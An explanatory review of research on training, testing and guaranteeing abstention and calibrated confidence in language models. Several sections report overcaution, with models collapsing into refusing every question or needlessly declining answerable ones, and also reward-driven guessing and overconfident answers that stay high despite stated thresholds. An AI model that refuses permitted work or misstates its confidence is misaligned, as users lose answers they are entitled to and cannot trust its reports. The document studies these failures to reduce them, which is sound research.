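The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 150 patients in the first column benefit and 60 of the 100 in the second. The doctor's opinion is informative too, because 60% of patients benefit when it is favourable and 40% when it is doubtful. But when both are favourable, only 40% of patients benefit. This could happen if one misleading symptom leads both the doctor and the classifier to favourable predictions.

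If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should treat only when the two disagree, which is the right decision for 190 patients. No sensible doctor would guess this rule from the confidence figures. Among rules where higher confidence never makes treatment less likely, the best is to treat unless both are doubtful, which is right for 180 patients.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human alignment. If $h$ is the person's confidence and $b$ the classifier's, then for any $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$, perfect alignment requires

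$$P(Y=1 \mid h,\, b) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid h',\, b')$$

If the person and the AI are both at least as confident in one case as in another, the first case must be at least as likely to have a positive outcome. If this holds, a best possible decision rule exists that never penalises higher confidence.

One way to achieve this is to calibrate the classifier separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, it would report 20% or 80% for patients the doctor is doubtful about, and 80% or 40% for the others. The doctor could then simply treat whenever the figure is above 50%. The doctor would have to give an opinion before the system showed its figure, and the developer would need enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

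There is still little evidence that alignment improves real decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. As the theory assumes, people's confidence rose with the classifier's, whatever they had thought at first. Alignment was best on the city photographs, the only task on which people with advice distinguished the two possible labels better than the advice alone did. The difference was tiny (an AUROC of 0.847 against 0.844), and the tasks differ in many other ways. The researchers call for an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

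### How much better discrimination helps

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of discrimination directly. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer. Each person had 100 attempts with one of five simulated assistants and saw the right answer after each attempt.

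| AI accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last assistant was no better at the task than the people it advised, yet they did as well with it as with the best of the more accurate ones. The reason is that people could follow it when it was confident and rely on their own judgement when it wasn't. If an AI is right with probability $\theta$ and its confidence reveals every error, someone who is right with probability $h$ on the remaining cases can reach an accuracy of

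$$\theta + (1-\theta)h$$

With $\theta = 0.55$ and $h = 0.55$, this is about 80%, close to the 78% that people achieved. If confidence is uninformative, people do best by always following whichever of the two is more accurate, which gives 66% with the first assistant.

The formula also shows why Steyvers and colleagues' participants gained nothing from better warnings. When $h$ is low, spotting the AI's errors adds little, because the person can't correct them. In Li and Steyvers' theoretical model, someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so discrimination doesn't affect the result.

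An AUROC of 0.99 is far above what current methods achieve with language models. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy averaged 0.790, which is closest to the second assistant in the table. People with that assistant ended up only 2 points more accurate than people whose assistant had useless confidence scores. They also saw the right answer after every attempt, feedback that chatbot users rarely get, so they could learn how much to trust the confidence scores.

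## Training models to abstain

An AI system's expressions of doubt are useful only if they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Developers can try to train a system to do this during post-training, but the usual way of scoring answers makes this harder.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a 100-question test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A model reliably answers 60 of the questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it abstains on those 40 questions, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect to score 64 and make 36 errors. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, because wrong guesses aren't penalized. If the test deducted a point for each error, the model's expected score from guessing would fall to 28.

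Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that abstaining is never a model's best response under a right-or-wrong grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to different answers being accepted. They also examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, as of mid-2025. Nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one containing invented facts, so a guess may still score higher than an honest abstention.

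Comparing versions of a system by accuracy alone can lead a developer to reject the safer one. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%, while the share it answered incorrectly fell from about 44% to 14%.

Reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring as its reward. The model writes several responses to each training question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

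### Examples at the edge of a model's knowledge

A developer can train a model on examples that show it when to abstain. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early method, R-Tuning, builds these examples. The developer samples several of the model's answers to each training question. If none is right, the developer replaces the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

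In the version Pan and colleagues tested, the model answered each question 256 times. This is a lenient test of knowledge, since a question the model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing by getting at least one correct answer. The labels also describe the model when it was sampled, so they can go out of date as training changes which questions it can answer.

Results depended heavily on the starting model. Pan and colleagues measured abstention with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted). On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, R-Tuning had the best F1 of five methods with Qwen3-8B and the worst with Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model trained with R-Tuning also answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for the one trained with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method.

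### Rewarding three outcomes

TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard question, with one right answer, five errors and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so it favors the right answer and the abstentions over the errors. If errors also scored 0, the average would be 0.125, and training would make abstentions and errors less likely by treating them equally.

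In practice, this kind of training can produce a model that never abstains or one that always does. Terven and colleagues point out one cause of the first failure. They score a right answer $1-\tau$ and a wrong one $-\tau$, so raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers both scores by the same amount. If all eight responses are answers, their average falls by that amount too, so each score stays the same distance from the average and training doesn't change. Raising $\tau$ to penalize wrong answers more therefore has no direct effect until the model happens to abstain.

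In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced both too little and too much abstention in a maze game by varying the reward for abstaining. The player received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, $c$ for retreating to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Training almost eliminated retreats when $c$ was 0.1, but at every tested value of 0.3 or more, the player soon retreated every time. With $c = 0.4$, a small language model learned to abstain on every math problem it was trained on.

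Their explanation is that ordinary training gives a very weak signal once one outcome dominates. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, retreat and error. Ordinary training maximises the expected reward

$$J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

If a softmax over three raw scores produces these probabilities, the gradient for the success score is $p_S(1-J)$. For a player that retreats 99% of the time and succeeds 0.5% of the time, with $c = 0.4$, this is only 0.003. Arora and colleagues maximise a different quantity:

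$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The gradient is now about 0.6, roughly 200 times as large, because the logarithm of $p_S$ falls steeply as success becomes rare. The method still needs some successes to learn from, and at a success rate of 0.5%, about 96% of groups of eight attempts contain none. This fits the team's finding that more attempts per task improved results.

The mix of training questions can also cause a collapse. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on questions about who held a role or relationship at a given time. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, and always abstained when the team raised that share to 50%.

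TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, encourages abstaining more on harder questions. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that were right, TIAR adds $1-2\hat p$ to the training signal for abstentions. In the example with one right answer and five wrong ones, $\hat p$ is 1/6, so TIAR adds 0.67. With five right and one wrong, it would add −0.67. The team adds the term after comparing the rewards, because changing the reward itself also raised the group average on hard questions and weakened the signal for rare right answers.

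Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but TIAR's adjustment doesn't move the threshold between abstaining and answering. The adjustment changes sign at $\hat p = 0.5$, where the two options already break even under TruthRL, so it only strengthens the signal. Its measured benefit was small. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, and on six representative ones the two methods differed by at most 2.1 points. The team trained each model only once, so chance could explain differences of this size.

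### Naming what is missing

Answering "I don't know" is of limited use to someone who forgot to supply a fact. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and then identify the missing information. One of their examples is a problem that requires finding $x^2+y$ but never defines $y$.

The model first learned from 4,600 worked examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On these, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly identified the problem. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

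These rewards score a wild guess at an answerable question higher than an admission of ignorance. The model therefore learns to recognise questions that have no answer, but not to decline answerable questions when it never learned the answer.

It did learn the narrower skill. On the team's own test, it declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2% and 46.5%. Prompting alone produced much of the gain. With five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original model reached 59.2% and 44.4%.

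### Training for a stated level of caution

A single fixed reward for abstaining can't suit both tasks where errors are minor and tasks where they are serious. Arora and colleagues therefore trained each model to work at five levels of caution, set by an instruction at the end of each mathematics problem. The least cautious instruction was to attempt an answer even when unsure, and the most cautious was to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." The reward for abstaining rose with the level of caution from 0 to 0.8, which corresponds to confidence thresholds for answering from 0% to 80%.

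On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems at the lowest level of caution and 8.9% at the highest. Its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so it evidently abstained mostly on problems it would have got wrong.

The model was still overconfident at the highest level. Right answers made up at most 20.9% of the total at the lowest level, and so at most about 18% at the highest. With 8.9% wrong at that level, about a third or more of the answers it gave were errors, although an 80% threshold should allow at most a fifth. Always abstaining would have scored slightly better under the training reward.

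### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also learn to state a probability and leave the decision to the user. The expected reward should then be highest when the model reports its true chance of being right, but some natural choices of reward don't meet this condition. Suppose a model that reports confidence $q$ gains $q$ if it is right and loses $q$ if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is $q(2p-1)$. At $p = 0.7$, the expected reward is 0.28 for reporting 0.7 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

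The Brier score removes this incentive, because its expected value is best when a model reports its true chance of being right. A method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) combines it with a reward for accuracy. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $y-(y-q)^2$. By the earlier formula, its expected value is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a model's stated confidence matches its probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p^2$, so it also gains by becoming more accurate. Without the separate reward for accuracy, it could get the maximum score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

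Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask the model for its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The first estimate should predict how often the model solves the problem, so its target is the share of correct answers across several attempts. The second is about a single answer, so its target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other two.

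The team trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the smaller model's calibration error was 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.211 for training on accuracy alone. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about one percentage point lower than the model trained on accuracy alone.

### Training the model or selecting its answers

Terven and colleagues compared letting a model decide whether to abstain with leaving that decision to a separate component that checks the model's answers. They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from TriviaQA, and trained each version three times.

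The first approach used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. Of its four variants, the first compared responses in groups of four and the second in groups of eight. The third also showed the model each question at all three training thresholds instead of one. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the actual penalty did not change with the stated threshold.

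The second approach left the model unchanged. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions four times, and a separate copy, the selector, was trained to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated probability exceeded the threshold. A simpler filter, included for comparison, used the original model's P(True) score, calibrated on the same 500 questions as the selector.

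The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which the team used in the reinforcement learning. A model that always abstains gets a net score of zero. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, which the team did not use for training or calibration.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA net score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
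| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| RL, groups of four | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| RL, groups of eight | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| RL, all thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| RL, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
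| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

All four variants did much better than prompting alone, but only one had a positive net score on TriviaQA. The differences between the variants varied too much across training runs to show which changes helped. For instance, making the penalty match the stated threshold improved the score in two runs and lowered it in the third.

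The selector outperformed the filter in all three runs, on average raising coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reducing selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The improvement differed by threshold. At 65%, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's answers were wrong less often (16.2% against 23.0%). At 85%, the filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% with a risk of 11.3%. Refitting the filter with the selector's training labels did not improve it, so the selector must have learned to use information that was not in the original score.

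The selector also took little time to train, under two hours for all three runs, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 runs of reinforcement learning. But the comparison was uneven, because limited computing power led the team to use only 504 questions for the reinforcement learning.

On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities were too high. At the 85% threshold, 33.8% of its answers were wrong, when fewer than 15% should have been. Recalibrating it on labelled NQ-Open questions might have corrected much of this overconfidence, but the team kept the TriviaQA calibration to test transfer.

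Automatic grading accounts for part of the shortfall. It required an exact match with a listed answer, and a review of 150 responses found 40 that had been wrongly marked as errors. Correcting these raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to show whether the selector was better or worse than always abstaining.

### Whether trained abstention transfers

Zhou and colleagues report the most discouraging evidence. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test. After reinforcement learning on the easier of two sets of questions about time, it did so on 11. The number of answerable SQuAD questions it declined also fell, from 1,047 to 4. Training had therefore stopped the model from abstaining indiscriminately, with no sign that it had learned to abstain more selectively.

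The reward explains much of this. A correct abstention earned 1, a right answer earned 2, and a wrong answer had no penalty. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly when an answer exists, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance that no answer exists is above about 55%. After training on the harder questions about time, the model also became reluctant to abstain on those questions, so its overconfidence was not just a failure of transfer. The study is good evidence that training on one subject can suppress abstention on others, but weak evidence about the effect of rewards that penalise errors.

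Supervised examples transferred better in the same study. After training on the easier questions about time, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 1,062 unanswerable SQuAD questions, up from 193. Its mistaken abstentions also rose, from 19 to 330.

Liang and colleagues report gains on two benchmarks that their model had not seen in training. On Abstain-QA, it declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, while needless refusals rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is modest evidence that the model abstains selectively on new questions. On SelfAware, it declined 91.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 82.3%, but the team did not report needless refusals, so the gain could come from the model declining more questions of every kind.

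The same doubt applies to the mathematics models that Arora and colleagues tested on AbstentionBench. Their F1 rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, above the 0.590 of an ordinary assistant of similar size. The instructions about caution clearly still worked on new subjects. It is less clear whether the models abstained on the right questions, because a model that always abstained would have an F1 of 0.667 on a set where half the questions are unanswerable.

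Results for stated confidence are similarly mixed. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics, and the table shows how those models did on science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions. "Before" refers to models that had learned only the format for stating confidence.

| Test | Model size | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 7 billion | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
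| GPQA | 30 billion | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved in every test, but on GPQA the smaller model's stated confidence was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence. On SimpleQA, both models were right only about 5% of the time and remained badly overconfident. These tests only measured stated confidence, and nobody used it to decide when the models should abstain.

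### Answers withheld needlessly

Training a model to decline unanswerable questions also makes it decline some answerable ones. Abstain-R1 refused 20.4% of the answerable questions in its main test. Liang and colleagues call the increase modest, because the original model already refused 18.8%. A better comparison is a version they trained without any unanswerable questions, which refused only 0.5% of the answerable questions and answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 57.2% for Abstain-R1. However, that version declined just 4.4% of the unanswerable questions.

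The reward affects this balance. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, needless refusals rose to 36.2%.

A separate selector also withholds right answers. In the TriviaQA test by Terven and colleagues, an uncalibrated version of the filter released right answers to about 46% of questions, and the selector did so for about 26%. The candidate answers were identical, so the selector must have withheld right answers to at least 19% of questions. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, it is reasonable to lose some right answers in order to reduce errors, but the user can't tell which of the withheld answers were right.

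### Controlling abstention without training it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026) that developers may not need abstention training. They note that a trained model usually has a single rate of answering, whereas anyone can adjust a threshold on a separate confidence score. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed.

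To find out what abstention training adds, researchers compared methods at the same coverage. A model can then make fewer errors only by answering better or by withholding a larger share of its wrong answers. Suppose a model originally gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training reduces that to 35, and the system then abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it would have answered wrongly. That leaves 11 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of about 16%.

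Across nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model had got wrong. When the original model abstained based on a semantic entropy threshold instead, the figure was 84.6%, compared with 59.5% for token probability. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the original model with the semantic entropy threshold, because its training had also improved its answers.

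Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe on their activations to decide which answers to show. At the same coverage, this method's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 points below R-Tuning's, though it beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It did at least as well as abstention training on average and kept coverage adjustable, which supports using it as the baseline for new training methods.

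Like other probes, this one may lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The method also only works if there is a finished answer to withhold, and a system that acts step by step may not have one. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. With no reward for playing safe, the model completed 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. When an unfinished but safe game earned half a point, it completed 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. The team suspects that cautious play kept the model in positions from which it could still finish. A filter applied at the end of the game could not have prevented the losses, because the model would already have hit the mine.

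## Verifying that a model abstains when it should

A claim that a model "hallucinates 5% of the time" is weak evidence that it abstains when it should, because the figure depends on which questions the model received and how many it declined. A curve showing how errors change with the share of questions the model answers is better evidence, and so is a sample large enough to put an upper bound on the failure rate. A mathematical guarantee is the strongest evidence, but it holds only under conditions that everyday use may not meet.

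### Risk–coverage curves

To draw a risk–coverage curve, a tester has the system answer every question in a set with known answers, then ranks the system's answers by confidence. Keeping only the most confident answer gives the first point on the curve, keeping the top two gives the second, and so on. The horizontal axis is coverage and the vertical axis is selective risk.

Suppose a system answers ten questions, and its fifth, eighth and tenth most confident answers are wrong. The table gives some points on its curve.

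| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The right-hand end of the curve shows the error rate when the model never abstains, here 30%. If confidence didn't predict whether an answer was correct, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%. When confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones well, the curve stays low until coverage is high. For someone who can accept 15% of answers being wrong, the curve shows that this system could answer 70% of the questions.

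A common summary is the area under the curve, which *UtilityBench* (2026) describes as integrating the error rate among accepted answers. A smaller area is better, but the measure includes levels of coverage at which nobody would use the system. It also counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong film title as equally bad.

A single hallucination rate is one point on a curve of error rate against coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Suppose one model gets 5% of its answers wrong at 30% coverage, and another gets 10% wrong at 80% coverage. These two rates aren't enough to tell which model is more reliable, because a stricter confidence threshold might lower the second model's error rate to 3% at 30% coverage.

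The share of a model's answers that are wrong also depends on how many test questions are unanswerable, even when the model's behavior stays the same. For example, a model might answer 80% of answerable questions, get 5% of those answers wrong, and also answer 20% of unanswerable questions. If half the test questions are unanswerable, 24% of its answers will be wrong. If only 1% are unanswerable, 5.2% of its answers will be wrong.

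A curve shows what each threshold would have achieved on the test questions. If a developer picks the best-looking threshold from that curve, it will probably do a little worse on new questions, so the final check needs separate data. Even a check on separate data may not be enough if the questions later change. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds on held-out questions but claims no guarantee for its error rates in that case.

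### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model correctly abstains on all 300 unanswerable questions in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails on a share $p$ of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent questions is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a model correctly abstains on all 300 test questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 1.6%. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

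The bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the 300. If all 300 were about charts with the picture removed, the bound does not cover how often the model invents a court case.

The questions must also be independent. If a tester writes ten templates and fills each in 30 ways, the model may treat all 30 versions of a template alike. In that case, the test effectively contains ten observations, and the upper bound is 26%.

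Selective risk has a similar problem, because only answered questions count towards it. If a system answers 20 of 1,000 questions and gets none wrong, the upper bound on its selective risk is 14%. The left-hand end of a risk–coverage curve often looks excellent because it rests on very few answers.

### Tests that state the penalty

A sensible confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty for an error, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They tested four frontier models this way on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, lists penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The whole experiment cost less than $2,800, so such tests are cheap enough to run routinely.

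Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that all four models responded to the penalty, abstaining more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below a model that always abstains.

With a penalty of $L$, a score below zero means that more than one in $L+1$ of the answers given were wrong. So over a quarter of each model's answers were wrong when the prompt called for at least 75% confidence, and over a tenth were wrong when it called for 90%.

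SimpleQA's difficulty contributes to this result. A model that never abstained but got 90% of the questions right on an easier test would score $0.9 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ at a penalty of 3, so a positive score on easy questions is weak evidence of good abstention. The negative scores are more informative, because the models would have scored 0 by abstaining on every question.

A higher penalty for wrong answers makes a test stricter, but the test also needs more questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models after telling them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least about 99% confident. Confirming that fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong takes about 300 answers without an error, not counting abstentions.

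Moon also tested whether models that abstain more are following the threshold. He used 500 factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, and others also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Threshold in the prompt | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
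|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed how often the models abstained, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less at the higher thresholds. A tester who tried only the 75% threshold with the extra line might have concluded that the models were following a strict rule.

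One of Moon's checks doesn't require knowing the right answers. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90% if its confidence in the answer stays the same. Without the extra line, the models failed this check on 13.5% of questions on average, and one failed on 40%. Passing proves little, since a model that always abstains also passes.

Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it, so that the decision didn't depend on the models' own confidence. The models still barely responded to the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, with about 14 billion parameters, did much better on this task but hardly changed their behaviour when deciding whether to give their own answers.

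Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon recalibrated P(True) on labelled questions and showed only answers that scored above the threshold. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, coverage fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. But when Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the method at the 75% threshold scored lower than always abstaining.

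Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The near-total insensitivity to the penalty that he found may not extend to frontier models, because Kalai and colleagues tested much larger models that did respond to it, but his recommendation is sensible either way.

### Conformal abstention

A test measures how well a chosen threshold works. Conformal abstention instead uses labelled questions to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The version in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) works as follows:

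1. Collect $n$ calibration questions with known answers, from the same source as the questions the system will later receive.
2. Have the model answer each one, and compute a confidence score, such as the number of sampled answers that agree with the answer given.
3. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.
4. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers $w$ that the system would have given on the calibration questions.
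5. Use the lowest threshold for which $(w+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions, the tolerance is 5%, and the score runs from 0 to 10. The fifth step then allows at most four wrong answers.

| Answer if the score is at least | Questions answered | Wrong answers | $(w+1)/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 70 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 55 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 35 | 1 | 0.02 |

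The system should therefore answer when the score is at least 8. Choosing the threshold this way guarantees that the probability of giving a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of calibration questions.

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question is then no more likely than any other to be one that the system gets wrong. Adding 1 to $w$ allows for the possibility that the system gets the new question wrong. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor. If the model is often wrong with full confidence, the procedure raises the threshold, if necessary until the system answers nothing.

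The 5% refers to all questions, including those the system declines, so the guarantee can easily give a false impression of how often the system's answers are wrong. In the example, 4 of the 55 answers given were wrong, a selective risk of 7.3%. If the system had answered only 10 questions and got 4 wrong, its selective risk would have been 40%, and the same guarantee would still have applied.

Another weakness is that the guarantee averages over calibration sets, while a developer has only one set, which may be a lucky one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also consider guarantees that hold with high probability for the set the developer uses. One simple version adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 99 questions and $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is 12 percentage points, which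 is more than the tolerance itself. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 15,000 questions.

Some methods control selective risk directly, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). There is a limit to what any such method can achieve. If a model would get a share $\mu$ of all questions wrong, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers it gives may be wrong, then it must abstain on at least

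$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the questions. It reaches this minimum only if every answer it withholds is wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated the minimum for several open models. They got an average of 44.1% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so a selective risk of 10% would require abstaining on at least 37.9%. On NQ-Open, they got 80.4% wrong and would have to abstain on at least 78.2%. Anyone can do this calculation before building a filter, and it may show that the target isn't worth pursuing with that model.

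Kotte also tested what happens when the new questions are not exchangeable with the calibration questions. He set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor given the outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16, but complete feedback is rare outside experiments.

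Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights, which companies often reduce to save memory. The audit covered eight small language models and 12 combinations of these settings.

The audit examined a related method, in which the system returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. Here "coverage" means the share of questions for which the set contains the correct answer, not the share that the system answers. The target coverage was 90%.

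On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, coverage of the correct answer was nominally guaranteed to be 90%. It averaged 90.2% when the models were calibrated and used with the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9%, and with the worst mismatch for each model it averaged 50.8%, even though the models' training and the source of the questions were the same. A likely reason is that the models ran at a low temperature, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a correct answer that isn't the model's top choice can easily fall below a cut-off calibrated at a higher temperature.

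The effect was much smaller on other datasets. On one set of classification questions, the worst mismatch lowered average coverage of the correct answer from 90.1% to 82.7%. Calibrating separately for every combination of settings, then using the most lenient cut-off, restored coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets of answers.

Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test abstention, but a confidence threshold for abstaining depends on the same kind of scores, so changing the settings could make it unreliable too. Changing what the model reads can have the same effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that the guarantee no longer holds when a model is calibrated alone and then shown other AI agents' answers. Developers therefore need to calibrate the complete system as people will use it, and recalibrate when any part changes.

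### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Some guarantees don't require new inputs to resemble the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one for classifiers with two labels, even when an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the inputs. The system must be allowed to abstain, and it must see a whole batch of new, unlabeled inputs before deciding which to classify.

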